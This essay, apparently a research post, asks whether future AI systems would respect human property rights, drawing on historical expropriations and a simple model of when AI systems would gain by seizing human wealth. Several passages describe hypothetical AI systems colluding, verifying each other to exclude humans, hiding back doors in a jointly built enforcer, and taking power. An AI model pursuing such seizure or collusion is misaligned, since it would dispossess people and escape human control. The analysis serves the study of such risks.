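Power made more difference. Jamaica's Maroons, people who had escaped slavery and their descendants, lived in the island's mountains. From about 1728, roughly a thousand of them fought a British force perhaps ten times as large. In 1739 the British gave up trying to defeat the largest group and signed a treaty with its leader, Cudjoe. It recognised his people as free and gave them 1,500 acres "for themselves and posterity for ever". In return, they had to help catch slaves who ran away later. Other Africans in Jamaica could bargain and keep promises just as well as Cudjoe, but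 the British went on treating them as property. The obvious difference was that the Maroons had made themselves so hard to defeat.

Their protection did not last for ever. In 1796, after a second war, the British deported just under 600 people to Nova Scotia from Cudjoe's old town, where the land had been theirs by treaty for 57 years.

### Those who can neither bargain nor fight

Newborn babies can own property, even though they cannot make an agreement, keep a rule or hurt anybody who robs them. The law also protects the property of people with severe mental disabilities, many of whom will never be able to do these things, so the expectation that babies will grow up and return the favour cannot be the only reason for such rights.

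Relatives and courts protect babies and disabled people who lack the power to protect themselves, partly because judges and voters were once babies and could become disabled. Legal personhood alone gives little protection when powerful people stop caring. Nazi doctors began killing disabled patients in 1939 and gassed about 70,000 of them before Hitler stopped the gassings in August 1941, after protests by relatives and clergy. Doctors then kept killing patients more quietly, with drugs and starvation.

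Assadi reckons that a dog can learn perhaps 50 or 100 words, which he doesn't think is enough for much of a negotiation. Pet dogs have no rights and are property, just as farmed pigs are, but most live far better than the pigs do because people are fond of them.

But this affection has limits. If a dog earns a fortune in films, the money belongs to its trainer. Over thousands of years, people have bred dogs to be more obedient and appealing, sometimes in ways that harm their health, and in many places people shoot or poison strays. A human for whom AI systems felt a similar affection might be comfortable, but would depend on their goodwill for everything.

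Assadi thinks the first advanced AI systems will probably love humans, as he believes Anthropic's Claude already does, but he doesn't want to rest his argument on that. Filan doubts that Claude's attitude is much evidence about Grok or Gemini, which other companies train. Assadi answers that developers at least know how to make today's kind of AI system fond of people, whether or not all of them choose to.

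### Which explanations survive

The table compares the four explanations with these cases. The entries are generalisations. Some enslaved people, for example, did revolt or have powerful friends.

| | Could make agreements | Kept rules towards others | Could make exclusion costly | Powerful people cared about them | Position in law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed pigs | No | Little | No | Little | Property |
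| Trained capuchins | Simple swaps | In the swaps | No | Somewhat | Property |
| Pet dogs | Barely | Often | No | Yes | Property |
| Enslaved Americans | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Few did | Property, but with legal duties |
| Maroons after 1739 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Few did | Free landowners |
| Babies | No | No | No | Yes | Persons who can own |

Being able to make agreements is neither necessary for legal rights nor enough to secure them, since babies have rights and enslaved people had almost none. Ants' inability to make agreements does explain why people don't hire them. If the same inability were the main reason the law excluded animals, humans would be safe, because they will always be able to talk to AI systems, but the history of slavery makes that safety doubtful.

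The reciprocity explanation fails on the same two cases. In Tommy's case, Peters answered that humans collectively can bear duties. That accounts for babies but not for Amy, who belonged to the same species as her owners. Reciprocity implies that humans will be safe if they obey the law and don't attack AI systems. Doing both is sensible, but enslaved people remained enslaved even when they obeyed every rule.

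Power and affection do better, especially together. The Maroons had power, and babies have the affection of people with power. Enslaved Americans eventually gained their freedom through both, as about 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the Civil War and many white voters had come to hate slavery. People love dogs but still own them, so affection alone seems to bring full legal rights only when it is very strong or when people see the weaker party as one of their own.

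If rights depend only on power, humans are safe as long as AI systems need or fear them, and become less safe once they don't. On this view, which is also Hume's, the exclusion of animals from the law looks like a fair warning to humans. If affection also counts, humans might keep their rights after that, but only if some powerful AI systems cared about them roughly as parents care about a child. If AI systems felt only the milder affection that people have for dogs, humans might be well looked after but own nothing.

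Most of these people and animals were outside the law from the start, but weak groups that begin inside it can also lose rights they already hold. Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out in his dissent in *Dred Scott* that free Black men could vote in five states before the Constitution existed. Two of those states, New Jersey and North Carolina, had taken the vote away from them by 1835. Both states still let free Black people own land, which suggests that a group can keep its property rights after losing political power, at least for a few decades and between members of the same species.

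## Whether AI systems could drop humans without endangering their own property

AI systems strong enough to take everything humans own would still have to live with each other afterwards. Assadi, who wants AI systems to own property themselves, expects this to restrain them, because any of them could be the next to lose its property. Whether that risk is enough to deter them depends mostly on how much there is to take from humans and how likely the taking is to spread to AI systems.

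### A small model of a seizure

The following model uses made-up numbers to extend the earlier example of AI systems robbing humans who own 1% or a third of all wealth. Suppose there are *N* kinds of AI that own 1 unit of wealth each, and humans own *h* units between them. If the AI systems seize the human property and share it equally, each kind has 1 + *h*/*N*. But the seizure weakens respect for property, which creates a chance *q* that any given kind later loses everything. On average, each kind ends up with (1 − *q*)(1 + *h*/*N*). Each kind gains from the seizure only if this is more than 1, the amount it would have kept by doing nothing.

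Seizing human property therefore pays if *q* is less than *h*/(*N* + *h*), the human share of all wealth.

A seizure would probably cause other losses, because humans would stop supplying whatever they still supplied and nervous owners would invest less. If each kind of AI loses *c* units this way, the condition becomes (1 − *q*)(1 + *h*/*N* − *c*) > 1. The last three columns of the table give the risk below which seizing is profitable when *N* = 10.

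| Human property (*h*) | Human share of wealth | No other cost | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1% | Never pays | Never pays |
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 5% | Never pays |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 31% | Never pays |
| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

AI systems are most tempted to seize human property while humans own most of the world's wealth, as they do now. Even if they lost half of what they had in the process, a seizure would be worth a very high risk. They could not carry one out at present, so the danger would come later, if they became strong enough to win while humans were still rich. In the earlier example, where human and AI wealth grew at different rates, humans still owned 75% of everything after ten years.

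The model leaves out where the property goes when a kind of AI loses everything. Suppose the AI systems have taken 5 units from humans, so that each of the ten kinds has 1.5, and nine of them then rob a tenth chosen at random. Each kind has a one in ten chance of ending with nothing and a nine in ten chance of ending with about 1.67, so the average is still 1.5. A system that wanted as many paperclips as possible, and cared only about the average, would have no reason to fear this. Fear of being robbed next restrains systems that dislike risk, or that expect the fighting to destroy a lot of wealth or the winnings to go to somebody new.

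### Systems that expect to become obsolete

Assadi's argument relies mainly on the weakest AI systems. In the interview with Filan, he imagines weak "A" systems, better "B" systems and excellent "C" systems, all doing different jobs. If the B and C systems robbed humans, the A systems would notice that they were now at the bottom.

Filan objected that owners who do some useful work are obviously different from owners who do none, so the AI systems could cut off the second group without threatening the first. Assadi again answered that those systems will become obsolete too. He also wondered whether AI systems might want to retire to enjoy what they had earned, though he didn't want his argument to depend on this. Filan pointed out that a company building an AI system would prefer that it not want to retire.

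This only works if the systems able to rob humans expect to be overtaken. Filan suggested that AI might eventually reach a physical limit, after which nobody could get more useful thinking out of an atom. Assadi replied that the best system for a job also depends on fashion and on how others behave, so a system could lose its place even if nobody built a cleverer one. He called this very speculative, and it also seems a weaker reason for restraint, since a very capable system whose products went out of fashion could presumably learn to make something else.

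#### When the best systems are safe

In Filan's example, the best AI systems do 60% of the work and will never become obsolete, weaker systems do 40%, and humans do none. If the best systems robbed humans, they would have no reason to fear being robbed next, but the weaker systems would. Assadi thinks the weaker systems might respond by going on strike or demanding higher wages.

The strike would deter the best systems from taking human property only if it cost them more than they gained. If they own 6 units and take 1 from humans, they become 17% richer, so the strike would have to cost them more than 1 unit. If they take 5 units, they become 83% richer, and the strike would have to cost them more than 5 of their 11 units, which is nearly half their wealth.

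Filan pointed out that the best systems might also want to rob the weaker ones, because they could run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Human conquerors have never been able to do that. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could threaten to wreck their own computers, which are easier to destroy than land. Filan thought owners would protect computers much better once the machines became valuable enough. Both treated the question as open.

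Assadi also replied that an economy will probably always want small, cheap models for simple repetitive jobs, so anyone who wiped them out would have to build more. That seems right, but it doesn't protect the small models' savings, because the best systems could replace models that owned property with new ones that owned nothing.

#### How many allies are enough

Economists have modeled the worry about being the next to lose property. In *Political Economy of Redistribution*, Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017) describe five players who divide ten units of wealth by repeated votes. Players 1 to 4 start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and player 5 starts with nothing. Player 5 makes the proposals and can veto any change. A proposal needs three votes to pass.

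If there were only one vote, player 5 could get players 1 and 2 to support taking everything from players 3 and 4. But there will be more votes, and players 3 and 4, who would then have nothing to lose, would help player 5 rob players 1 and 2 in the next one. Players 1 and 2 can foresee this, so they refuse.

So far this is what Assadi would expect, but the starting division isn't stable either. One possible outcome gives players 1, 2 and 3 three units each, player 4 nothing, and player 5 the remaining unit. The three equals protect each other from then on, because losing any one of them would expose the other two. Three are enough for this, so they don't need player 4, who began as the richest.

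Humans could be in player 4's position. Fear of being next would then give AI systems a reason to defend each other, but not to defend anyone whose support they didn't need. The result depends on the voting rule. If a change needs four votes, the same starting point leads to a division of 1, 3, 3, 1 and 2, so player 4 loses three units but keeps one.

Diermeier and colleagues also show that extra protection for one player can harm others. Suppose the three equals have three units each, and player 1 then gains a veto. Player 1 no longer needs the other two, so it has no reason to defend them. In one possible outcome, player 1 ends up with four units and players 2, 3 and 4 with one each. The best AI systems in Filan's example resemble player 1, since nobody can rob them whatever happens to the rest. The model leaves out fighting and production, and real alliances also depend on loyalty and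 habit. Still, it shows that careful, selfish owners can rob someone and then stop.

### An obvious place to stop

The result of the wealth model depends on *q*, which the dividing line between humans and AI that worries Grace could keep close to zero. Robbing humans would then be profitable even if they owned very little, as long as it cost less than it brought in. Grace also notes that conformity, which normally helps to preserve the law, might make the last waverers change sides faster once enough others had.

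American slavery is an uncomfortable precedent because White Americans took Black people's labour for more than two centuries without losing confidence in their own property rights. The line between the two groups was not natural in any deep sense, but it was visible, and the law repeatedly defined it.

Assadi doubts that a line between humans and AI would matter so much. Most divisions between groups, including fairly natural ones, never lead to war, and alliances often cut across them. Japan, for example, sided with Britain in the First World War and with Germany in the Second. He asks why the sides should be humans and AI systems rather than two mixed alliances. He thinks the most likely way to make the line important is to deny AI systems any rights, and points out that slave revolts have led to massacres of free people who had nothing in common except being free.

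Defenders of shared property also argue that a property system gains by including everyone. A payment network like Bitcoin is more useful when more people accept it, and it works without identifying them. AI systems that excluded humans would have to decide how to treat companies with both human and AI shareholders, or a digital copy of a person's brain. They would also have to start from a system in which humans are the registered owners of almost everything.

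The difficulty of removing humans from a system of law and property they share with AI systems probably protects them better than the benefit AI systems get from including them. Including someone is useful mainly because they have something to trade. Once humans had only land and shares to offer, AI systems could take those and trade them among themselves.

#### How owners react when someone else is robbed

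In *The Shield of Nationality*, Wellhausen provides some direct evidence on whether owners take another owner's loss as a warning, by studying how foreign companies respond when a government in a poorer country breaks its promises to one of them. Companies from the same country as the victim tend to see trouble coming and either fight or leave, while companies from other countries show "apparent indifference".

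In May 2009, for instance, a fire at a Russian-owned casino in Ukraine killed nine people, and the government closed every gambling business in the country. Almost half of the casinos had reopened a day later, including other branches of the Russian company. The Estonian company Olympic, which had 24 casinos and 655 employees there, could not legally reopen. It waited 27 days, gave up, and put its losses at about $28 million.

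Governments quite often seize foreign investments without driving all investors away. Between 1990 and 2013, governments in about 110 countries nationalised at least 150 foreign investments, and investors publicly sued more than 550 times. Yet foreign companies had 6.6 trillion dollars invested in these poorer economies in 2010.

This counts against the idea that any theft makes every owner nervous. However, Wellhausen thinks companies from one country react together because they share risks. The same treaties protect them, the same diplomats speak for them, and a quarrel between two governments can hurt them all. Companies in the same industry share less, since a company may gain from its competitor's loss. If humans and AI systems held property under the same statutes and relied on the same courts, AI systems would learn more from an attack on human property about how safe their own was.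 That supports Grace's view that separate laws for humans and AI would be dangerous.

#### Whether one robbery would start a chain

Even if robbing humans were a bad idea for almost every AI system, one might still try it. Filan, who had in mind how American settlers and the government broke their agreements with the Cherokee, suggested that each system might have a 0.5% chance of seizing something. If the systems decide independently, the chance that at least one seizes something is about 5% with ten systems and 39% with a hundred. Once one had done so, the others would have less reason to hold back.

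Having many kinds of AI leaves each with a smaller share of any loot and makes a secret majority harder to organise, but it also makes it more likely that one of them will start a robbery. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was a concern. He hoped AI systems would police each other to protect the whole arrangement, which would require the majority to act quickly against a robbery that did not yet affect them.

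### Systems that can check each other's intentions

Large conspiracies are difficult partly because human thieves have trouble trusting each other. AI systems might not have this problem. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI systems could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. If that proved too hard, two systems could jointly supervise the building of a third that would represent both. Humans could not safely join such a deal, because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

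Assadi thinks this would be harder than it sounds. Neural networks are opaque, even to themselves, so exchanging copies of their weights would not reveal everything each system might do. If two systems built an enforcer together, one could hide a back door in it, and less sophisticated systems might be unable to inspect it. A system that shows an opponent exactly what it can do may also give up an advantage.

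Humans could be in danger even if only some AI systems could verify each other's intentions. Suppose seven of the ten kinds of AI could do so, but the other three could not. The seven could promise never to rob each other and then take 1 unit from humans, which would make each of them 14% richer. If they also took the 3 units belonging to the other AI systems, they would be 57% richer. The excluded systems would have a strong reason to side with humans, but they would be outnumbered.

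Verification could also help keep the peace. Grace's plotters have to approach others without knowing who will report them. Being able to read minds would remove that danger, but it would also let law-abiding systems look for plots. Which effect was stronger would depend on who could demand an inspection, and people could set that in law while they still make the laws.

#### A single dominant system

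If there is only one AI system, *N* is 1 and *q* is 0 in the wealth model, so the system gains by taking human property whenever the property is worth more than the trouble of taking it. Assadi accepts that his argument can fail in this case.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat any number of copies as a single AI if they all work towards the same end without seriously competing. A billion copies of one AI, running on many computers, could therefore count as one owner in the wealth model, while a few dozen systems with different goals could count as a few dozen owners.

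Filan asked about two intermediate cases, one AI that pulls ahead slowly and twenty AIs that pull ahead very fast. Assadi thought both were worse than gradual progress by many systems but better than one system pulling ahead fast. For that last case, he suggested other remedies, such as punitive damages against companies that nearly cause a runaway improvement in AI.

### Three seizures

Assadi's main historical example is Soviet Russia, but governments have robbed particular groups many times, and the results differ a good deal.

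#### Russia, 1917–21

The Bolsheviks first seized aristocrats' estates and church property, and peasant communities got much of the land. According to *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012), the government then nationalised the banks in January 1918 and large industry in June. By November 1920, public ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

Peasants who had gained from the first seizures soon suffered from later ones. From early summer 1918 the government took their grain, at first accusing only the richer peasants of hoarding and later setting quotas for whole villages and regions. The aristocrats are the closest parallel in this history to idle human owners, and the seizures spread from them to people who grew food in well under a year.

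Assadi's figures for the collapse are fairly accurate. The table compares them with Harrison and Markevich's estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union. The Bolsheviks took power late in 1917, so the last column is a fairer test of what happened under their rule.

| | Assadi's figure for the fall | Fall from 1913 to 1921 | Fall from 1917 to 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 80% | 84% | 78% |
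| Small-scale industry | Not given | 51% | 37% |
| Farming | 40% (grain only) | 55% | 44% |
| National income | Not given | 62% | 54% |

Assadi also says that urban wages fell by about two-thirds. Money wages in fact fell by 96% in real terms, though factories had started to pay workers in goods.

The civil war alone does not seem to explain the decline. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, found that half of the fall in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants sowed a fifth less land in provinces with fighting, but also 12% less in provinces without it. Peasants had little reason to grow a surplus that officials would take. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation was probably the main cause, though they say the subject still needs a definitive study.

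This supports Assadi's claim that insecure property can ruin an economy. It is weaker evidence that one seizure encourages another by setting an example, because the Bolsheviks opposed private ownership in general and planned to seize more from the start. The collapse also did not stop them quickly. They gave up the policy only in 1921, when sailors and peasants threatened a new civil war.

#### Uganda, 1972

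In August 1972 Uganda's military ruler, Idi Amin, gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave. They were a small minority, mainly descended from migrants from British India, and owned much of the country's trade and industry. The order was supposed to apply to foreign citizens, but officials also rejected the papers of many Ugandan citizens. At least 50,000 people left. The government handed out more than 5,000 of their businesses and farms, many to soldiers and other supporters.

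The victims were about as clearly distinguished from other owners as a group can be, yet the seizures spread beyond them. In December 1972 Amin took over British companies and tea estates. In 1975 he decreed that all land belonged to the state, which legally turned African freeholders into tenants, although officials hardly enforced it.

Uganda's manufacturing output fell by roughly two-thirds between 1972, when Idi Amin expelled the country's Asian minority, and 1979. Sugar production, which had been about 150,000 tons a year in the late 1960s, had almost stopped by the early 1980s. The expulsion can't explain all of this decline, because Amin's soldiers were also killing people on a huge scale and a war drove him out in 1979. The expulsion also removed many of the people who knew how to run the factories, whereas seizing property from humans who no longer worked would not.

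#### Germany from 1933

Jews made up less than 1% of Germany's population in 1933 and owned about 100,000 businesses. By 1938 boycotts, threats and discriminatory laws had forced the owners of about two-thirds of these to close them or sell them to non-Jews, often for a fraction of their value. In April 1938 the government ordered Jews to register their property if it was worth more than 5,000 marks in total. After the pogrom that November it fined them a billion marks, which tax offices collected as a percentage of the registered property. A 1941 decree gave the state everything owned by Jews living abroad, including those it had deported. Lawyers, bank clerks and tax officials did much of this work using ordinary forms.

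The Nazis also seized the assets of trade unions and opposition parties, and forced the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers to give up his company. But most non-Jewish owners inside Germany kept their property, and some profited by buying Jewish firms cheaply. The state even sold its shares in several large banks back to private investors.

Germany's output rose by more than 40% between 1933 and 1938, mainly because the country was recovering from the Depression and rearming. The persecution of Jews did hurt the economy. Large companies that lost their Jewish managers did worse for years and lost market value equal to almost 2% of national income. This damage was far short of the ruin Assadi expects when a majority strips a minority of its property.

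Assadi draws a lesson from Nazi Germany using the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor known for the lines that begin "first they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. The persecution had gone further than he expected, and he later spent years in concentration camps. People who opposed the Nazis, or whom the Nazis reclassified as Jewish, lost their protection, but an obedient factory owner with no Jewish grandparents mostly kept his until the regime's war brought bombing and foreign occupation.

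#### What the cases say about the risk

Russia and Germany probably differed because the Bolsheviks rejected private ownership, whereas the Nazis wanted private industry to build their weapons and objected to particular owners. AI systems that took human property because humans were useless would adopt a rule that could later apply to themselves. If they took it because the owners were human, their case would be closer to Germany's, and the fear of being next would deter them less.

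Fear of being next did not prevent the first seizure in any of the three countries. Russian peasants took the nobles' land, and many Germans and Ugandans were glad to have their neighbours' shops. Assadi can fairly reply that AI systems will think further ahead than these people did. A seizure also took place in all three cases, so they cannot show how often the same fear has stopped people from attempting one.

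## What newcomers did to legal systems they first worked within

The governments that seized property in Russia, Uganda and Germany already controlled the law. AI systems would begin as newcomers working under other people's rules, and Assadi thinks this matters a great deal. In his view, when advanced groups have found it worthwhile to take everything from less advanced ones, the two sides have often been at war and shared no legal system. He expects a stronger party that develops within the weaker party's property system to stay in it.

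Assadi points out that conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses, for example, kept their lands throughout British rule. But owners can still lose a great deal. In the interview with Filan, Assadi accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational. He also says that if people denied AI systems all rights and eventually fought them, humans might end up like the Cherokee, with less than they were owed but still something. Testing his claim therefore means asking how much owners kept and whether they kept it because of shared law.

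### A company that began with a permit

The East India Company, founded in London in 1600, went to India to buy cloth and spices. It needed permission from the Mughal emperors, who came to rule most of the subcontinent, and opened a trading post at Surat in the 1610s. In 1686 it went to war with the Mughals over its trading terms and lost. Emperor Aurangzeb made it apologise and pay 150,000 rupees before he let it trade again. In 1698 it paid 1,300 rupees for the right to collect rent from three Bengal villages that grew into Calcutta.

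For about 150 years the East India Company mostly kept to Mughal law, but it was too weak to do much else. It also learned to exploit the law. In 1717 Emperor Farrukhsiyar let it trade in Bengal free of customs duties for 3,000 rupees a year. Company employees used its duty-free passes for their private trade and sold some to Indian merchants, so the nawabs, who governed Bengal in the emperor's name, lost revenue.

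Siraj ud-Daulah, the nawab of Bengal, captured Calcutta in 1756. Robert Clive retook it for the East India Company and defeated Siraj's much larger army at Plassey in June 1757, largely because several of the nawab's commanders had agreed to hold back. Bengal's richest bankers had also joined the plot. Mir Jafar, one of the commanders, became nawab and paid Clive £234,000. Assadi hopes that future alliances will mix humans and AI systems, but the alliance against Siraj mixed British and Indians and still brought down Bengal's government.

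The next nawab, Mir Qasim, responded lawfully to the abuse of passes. Indian merchants could owe duties of as much as 40%, so in 1763 he abolished inland duties for everyone to let them compete on equal terms. The Company's council in Calcutta demanded that he tax Indian merchants again, and the dispute led to war. In October 1764, at Buxar, the Company beat an alliance that included Mir Qasim and the emperor, Shah Alam II.

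#### The right to collect taxes

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam granted the East India Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. In return the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. It was formally the emperor's tax collector, but it now had the income of a large state, which it spent on its army and on Indian goods to ship to London. Within ten years it had stopped paying him.

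Bengalis still owned things, but they now depended on the Company to enforce their rights. Its agents pressed weavers to accept advance payments and then forbade them to sell to anyone else. A famine in 1769–70 killed between one and ten million people. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported that at least a third of Bengal's inhabitants had died, and that the Company had still collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. In 1775 a new British court in Calcutta hanged Nandakumar, an Indian official who had accused Hastings of taking bribes. The charge was forgery, which carried the death penalty in England but not in Bengal.

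#### What Indian owners kept

Indian landlords survived as a class. Under the Mughals, *zamindars* had collected rent from peasants and passed most of it to the state. In 1793 the East India Company declared the zamindars of Bengal the owners of their estates and fixed their tax permanently, at about ten-elevenths of the rent. The Mughals had never promised them so much security, but the Company auctioned the estates of those who paid late. By one estimate, estates owing 41% of the revenue of Bengal and Bihar went to auction between 1794 and 1807. Most of the buyers were other Indians. Peasants did worse, since the new law largely ignored their customary rights.

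Princes often lost territory through contracts. A ruler would agree to pay for Company troops in his state, and if he fell behind, the Company took land instead. In 1801 the nawab of Arcot signed away the government of the Carnatic, in the south-east, for a pension. From 1848 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, took over several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, including Satara, Jhansi and Nagpur. Hindu law let adopted sons inherit, but Dalhousie refused to recognise these rulers' adoptions. In 1856 he annexed Awadh, whose rulers had been allies of the Company for decades and had lent it money.

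Much of northern India rebelled the next year. After crushing the revolt, the British tried the last emperor, Bahadur Shah Zafar, for rebelling against the East India Company. The Company had collected Bengal's taxes in his grandfather's name. In March 1858 the British declared nearly all the land in Awadh forfeit, but soon gave most of it back to landlords who submitted. The British government took over from the Company and promised to honour its treaties with the princes. More than 500 princely states, covering about two-fifths of India, lasted until 1947.

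That supports Assadi's view that even a dominant power can see the value of secure ownership. But the British became more careful only after an expensive rebellion, and they had too few officials to govern India without Indian soldiers, clerks, landlords and princes. Humans with no useful work to offer AI would lack the protection of being needed.

### Treaties with the Cherokee

Settlers in North America also bought much of their land. The legal historian Stuart Banner argues that purchases and treaties mattered more than outright seizure, partly because the early colonists were too weak to seize much. Foner (2006), reviewing Banner's book *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, thinks Banner plays down the violence. For instance, a treaty gave the United States most of Ohio in return for payment, but only after its army had won the Battle of Fallen Timbers in 1794. Foner agrees with Banner that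 control of the legal system was as important a form of power as military force.

American law also limited who could buy Native land. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that Native nations had only a right to occupy their land. As The Christian Century recounts, the Court said that this right could be acquired "either by purchase or by conquest", and later rulings reserved both methods to the federal government. A nation that wanted to sell could therefore lawfully sell only to the federal government, which could also use its army to take the land.

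In the Treaty of Holston (1791), the United States guaranteed the Cherokee of the southern Appalachians all the land they had not given up. Assadi says that President Thomas Jefferson then encouraged them to take up modern farming, so that they would need less land and could part with the rest in a "semi-coerced sale". By Assadi's account, this policy worked well until Andrew Jackson abandoned it.

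The contrast between the two presidents is overstated. Foner points out that Native people had farmed for centuries before Jefferson offered to teach them. In a private letter of 1803, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay. He added that any tribe that took up arms should lose its whole country and be driven across the Mississippi. In 1802, his administration had also promised Georgia that it would end Native land rights within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. Georgia spent the next three decades demanding that the government keep this promise, which conflicted with the guarantee to the Cherokee.

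The Cherokee adapted about as well as any weaker group could. By 1828 they had their own writing system, a constitution and a newspaper, and the richest of them owned plantations worked by slaves. Georgia responded by declaring Cherokee laws void, barring Cherokee witnesses from testifying against white people, and giving away Cherokee land in a lottery.

In 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the Cherokee Nation's case against Georgia because the Nation was not a foreign state. The next year it heard a case brought by Samuel Worcester, a white missionary whom Georgia had sentenced to four years' hard labour for living on Cherokee land without a state licence. *Worcester v. Georgia* held that the state's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia still kept Worcester in prison until January 1833. President Jackson wrote that the decision had "fell still born" and did nothing to protect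 the Cherokee from the state.

Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830 by what Saunt, in *Unworthy republic*, calls a razor-thin margin. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed a treaty giving up all Cherokee land in the East. About 15,000 people signed a protest, but the Senate approved the treaty by a single vote. In 1838 soldiers forced the Cherokee from their homes, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps or on the way west. Saunt counts about 15,000 Cherokee among the 80,000 Native people the government expelled.

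#### Whether removal served American interests

Assadi argues that removal was irrational as well as unjust, because nations further west learned that the United States broke its promises and so fought harder. The government had budgeted $500,000 for removal and spent about $75 million, according to *‘Unworthy Republic’ Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*, a review of Saunt's book. In 1836 the policy accounted for more than 40% of federal spending. About 1,500 American soldiers died in the war to remove the Seminoles from Florida.

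However, many Americans gained. *Financing Dispossession* (Saunt, 2019) describes planters growing cotton with slave labour on land that had belonged to Native Americans months or years before. The South then dominated world cotton production for five decades. Slaveholders, land speculators and the bankers who financed them took much of the profit, while taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden. A seizure can therefore go ahead even if it leaves the stronger side as a whole worse off, provided those who expect to gain have enough votes.

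The damage to America's reputation is harder to find. The Pawnee still gave up 10 million acres by treaty in 1857, nearly twenty years after the Cherokee left Georgia. Lee (2017), in *Accounting for Conquest*, adds up what the United States paid Native nations between 1804 and 2012 for land in the Louisiana Territory, the area west of the Mississippi that it had bought from France. Including money from later lawsuits, the total is over $2.6 billion, compared with the $15 million paid to France. Lee still concludes that the government drastically underpaid the Native nations.

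Distrust may well have prolonged some of the wars, as Assadi says. But most western Native nations had no other lawful buyer for their land and could not keep settlers out, so they had to deal with the United States whether they trusted it or not. If AI systems had all the power, humans could be in the same position.

Courts have been slow to help since. In 2001 a judge awarded the Cayuga Nation about $248 million for land that New York had acquired illegally two centuries earlier. Appeal judges cancelled the award in 2005, ruling that such an old claim would disrupt the lives of people who had since settled there, so the stability of property by then favoured the newcomers' successors.

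### New Zealand's Native Land Court

Māori owned over 60 million acres in 1800 and 7 million in 1911, much of it poor farmland. The colonial government confiscated a few million acres after the wars of the 1860s, but settlers and the government bought the rest. Banner (2000), in *Conquest by Contract*, asks how people could sell so much land and end up so poor.

The early colonists worked within Māori custom. Those who wanted land approached the chiefs, who consulted everyone with a claim to it and shared out the payment. In the Treaty of Waitangi (1840), Britain recognised Māori ownership but gave the Crown the sole right to buy, which kept prices low. In Hawke's Bay, on the North Island, the government paid about sixpence an acre between 1851 and 1862. Once private buyers could compete in 1865, they paid over 13 shillings an acre, 27 times as much.

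During the 1850s many North Island tribes united under a king and agreed to stop selling. The agreement held partly because a sale needed broad consent within a tribe, so a minority could block it. The colony's parliament, which had no Māori members, then changed the rules. The Native Lands Act of 1865 set up a court to convert tribal land into titles that individuals could sell. Banner explains how one person could now set off the sale of a whole block:

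1. One member of a tribe, perhaps in debt, asks the court to decide who owns the land. Everyone else has to take part or risk losing their share.
2. The court names, say, 500 joint owners. Under English law, each may use the whole block and may lease that right to an outsider.
3. A settler leases one share and puts his cattle on all the land.
4. The other 499 cannot remove him legally, and few have the money to buy cattle of their own. Selling to him starts to look better than getting nothing.

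In its early years the court usually named no more than ten owners, who could keep the proceeds. In Hawke's Bay, 569,000 acres belonging to nearly 4,000 people passed to 250. Māori also paid most of the costs. According to Boast's *Te tango whenua*, surveys alone could cost 20–25% of a block's value, and families had to pay for food and lodging during long hearings. Judges considered only what they heard in court, so owners who stayed away could lose their land to a stranger who lied.

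The court issued titles to 5,013,839 acres in less than seven years. Between 1865 and 1899, British buyers acquired about 11 million acres on the North Island through the court.

The judges did not always do as the government wished, but independent judges offer limited protection when the other side writes the laws. Boast notes that the judges insisted on hearing cases about confiscated land at Tauranga until parliament passed a law to keep them out.

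Banner thinks Māori would have ended up much poorer even if every buyer had been honest and every seller well informed, because the settlers had designed the market. AI systems could make humans poorer in the same way if they gained influence over who may sell, what counts as proof of ownership and who pays for disputes.

The law did leave Māori with claims they could press later. In the 1840s, settlers who bought land around Nelson promised to reserve a tenth of it, or 15,100 acres, for the Māori owners, but set aside fewer than 3,000. The owners' descendants reached a settlement with the government in 2025.

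### Tasmania

Most of Assadi's account of Tasmania is misleading or wrong. He regards it as the most plausible case in which total expropriation was rational, which he attributes to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of a shared property system. He says the Tasmanians resembled humans of half a million years ago, had no authorities to negotiate with, and are now "basically extinct".

*Homo sapiens* did not exist half a million years ago. Rising seas did cut Tasmania off for roughly 10,000 years, and its people had stopped eating scaled fish and making bone tools. The claim that they could not light fires is much weaker. The botanist Beth Gott argued in 2002 that it rests on a lack of evidence.

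Aboriginal Tasmanians could negotiate with the colonists. The British settled Tasmania in 1803, and from the mid-1820s Aboriginal bands fought a guerrilla war that killed more than 200 colonists. Colonists killed many hundreds of Aboriginal people. In 1830 some 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts marched in a line across the settled districts to drive out the bands, and caught two people. The governor, George Arthur, had more success when he sent George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, to talk to the bands with the help of Aboriginal guides. In 1831 Robinson told Mannalargenna, a leader in the north-east, that his people could stay in their own district if they stopped attacking colonists.

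Arthur instead had the survivors sent to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. The historian Henry Reynolds drew attention to a petition eight of them sent to Queen Victoria in 1846. They said they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur and had kept their side of it.

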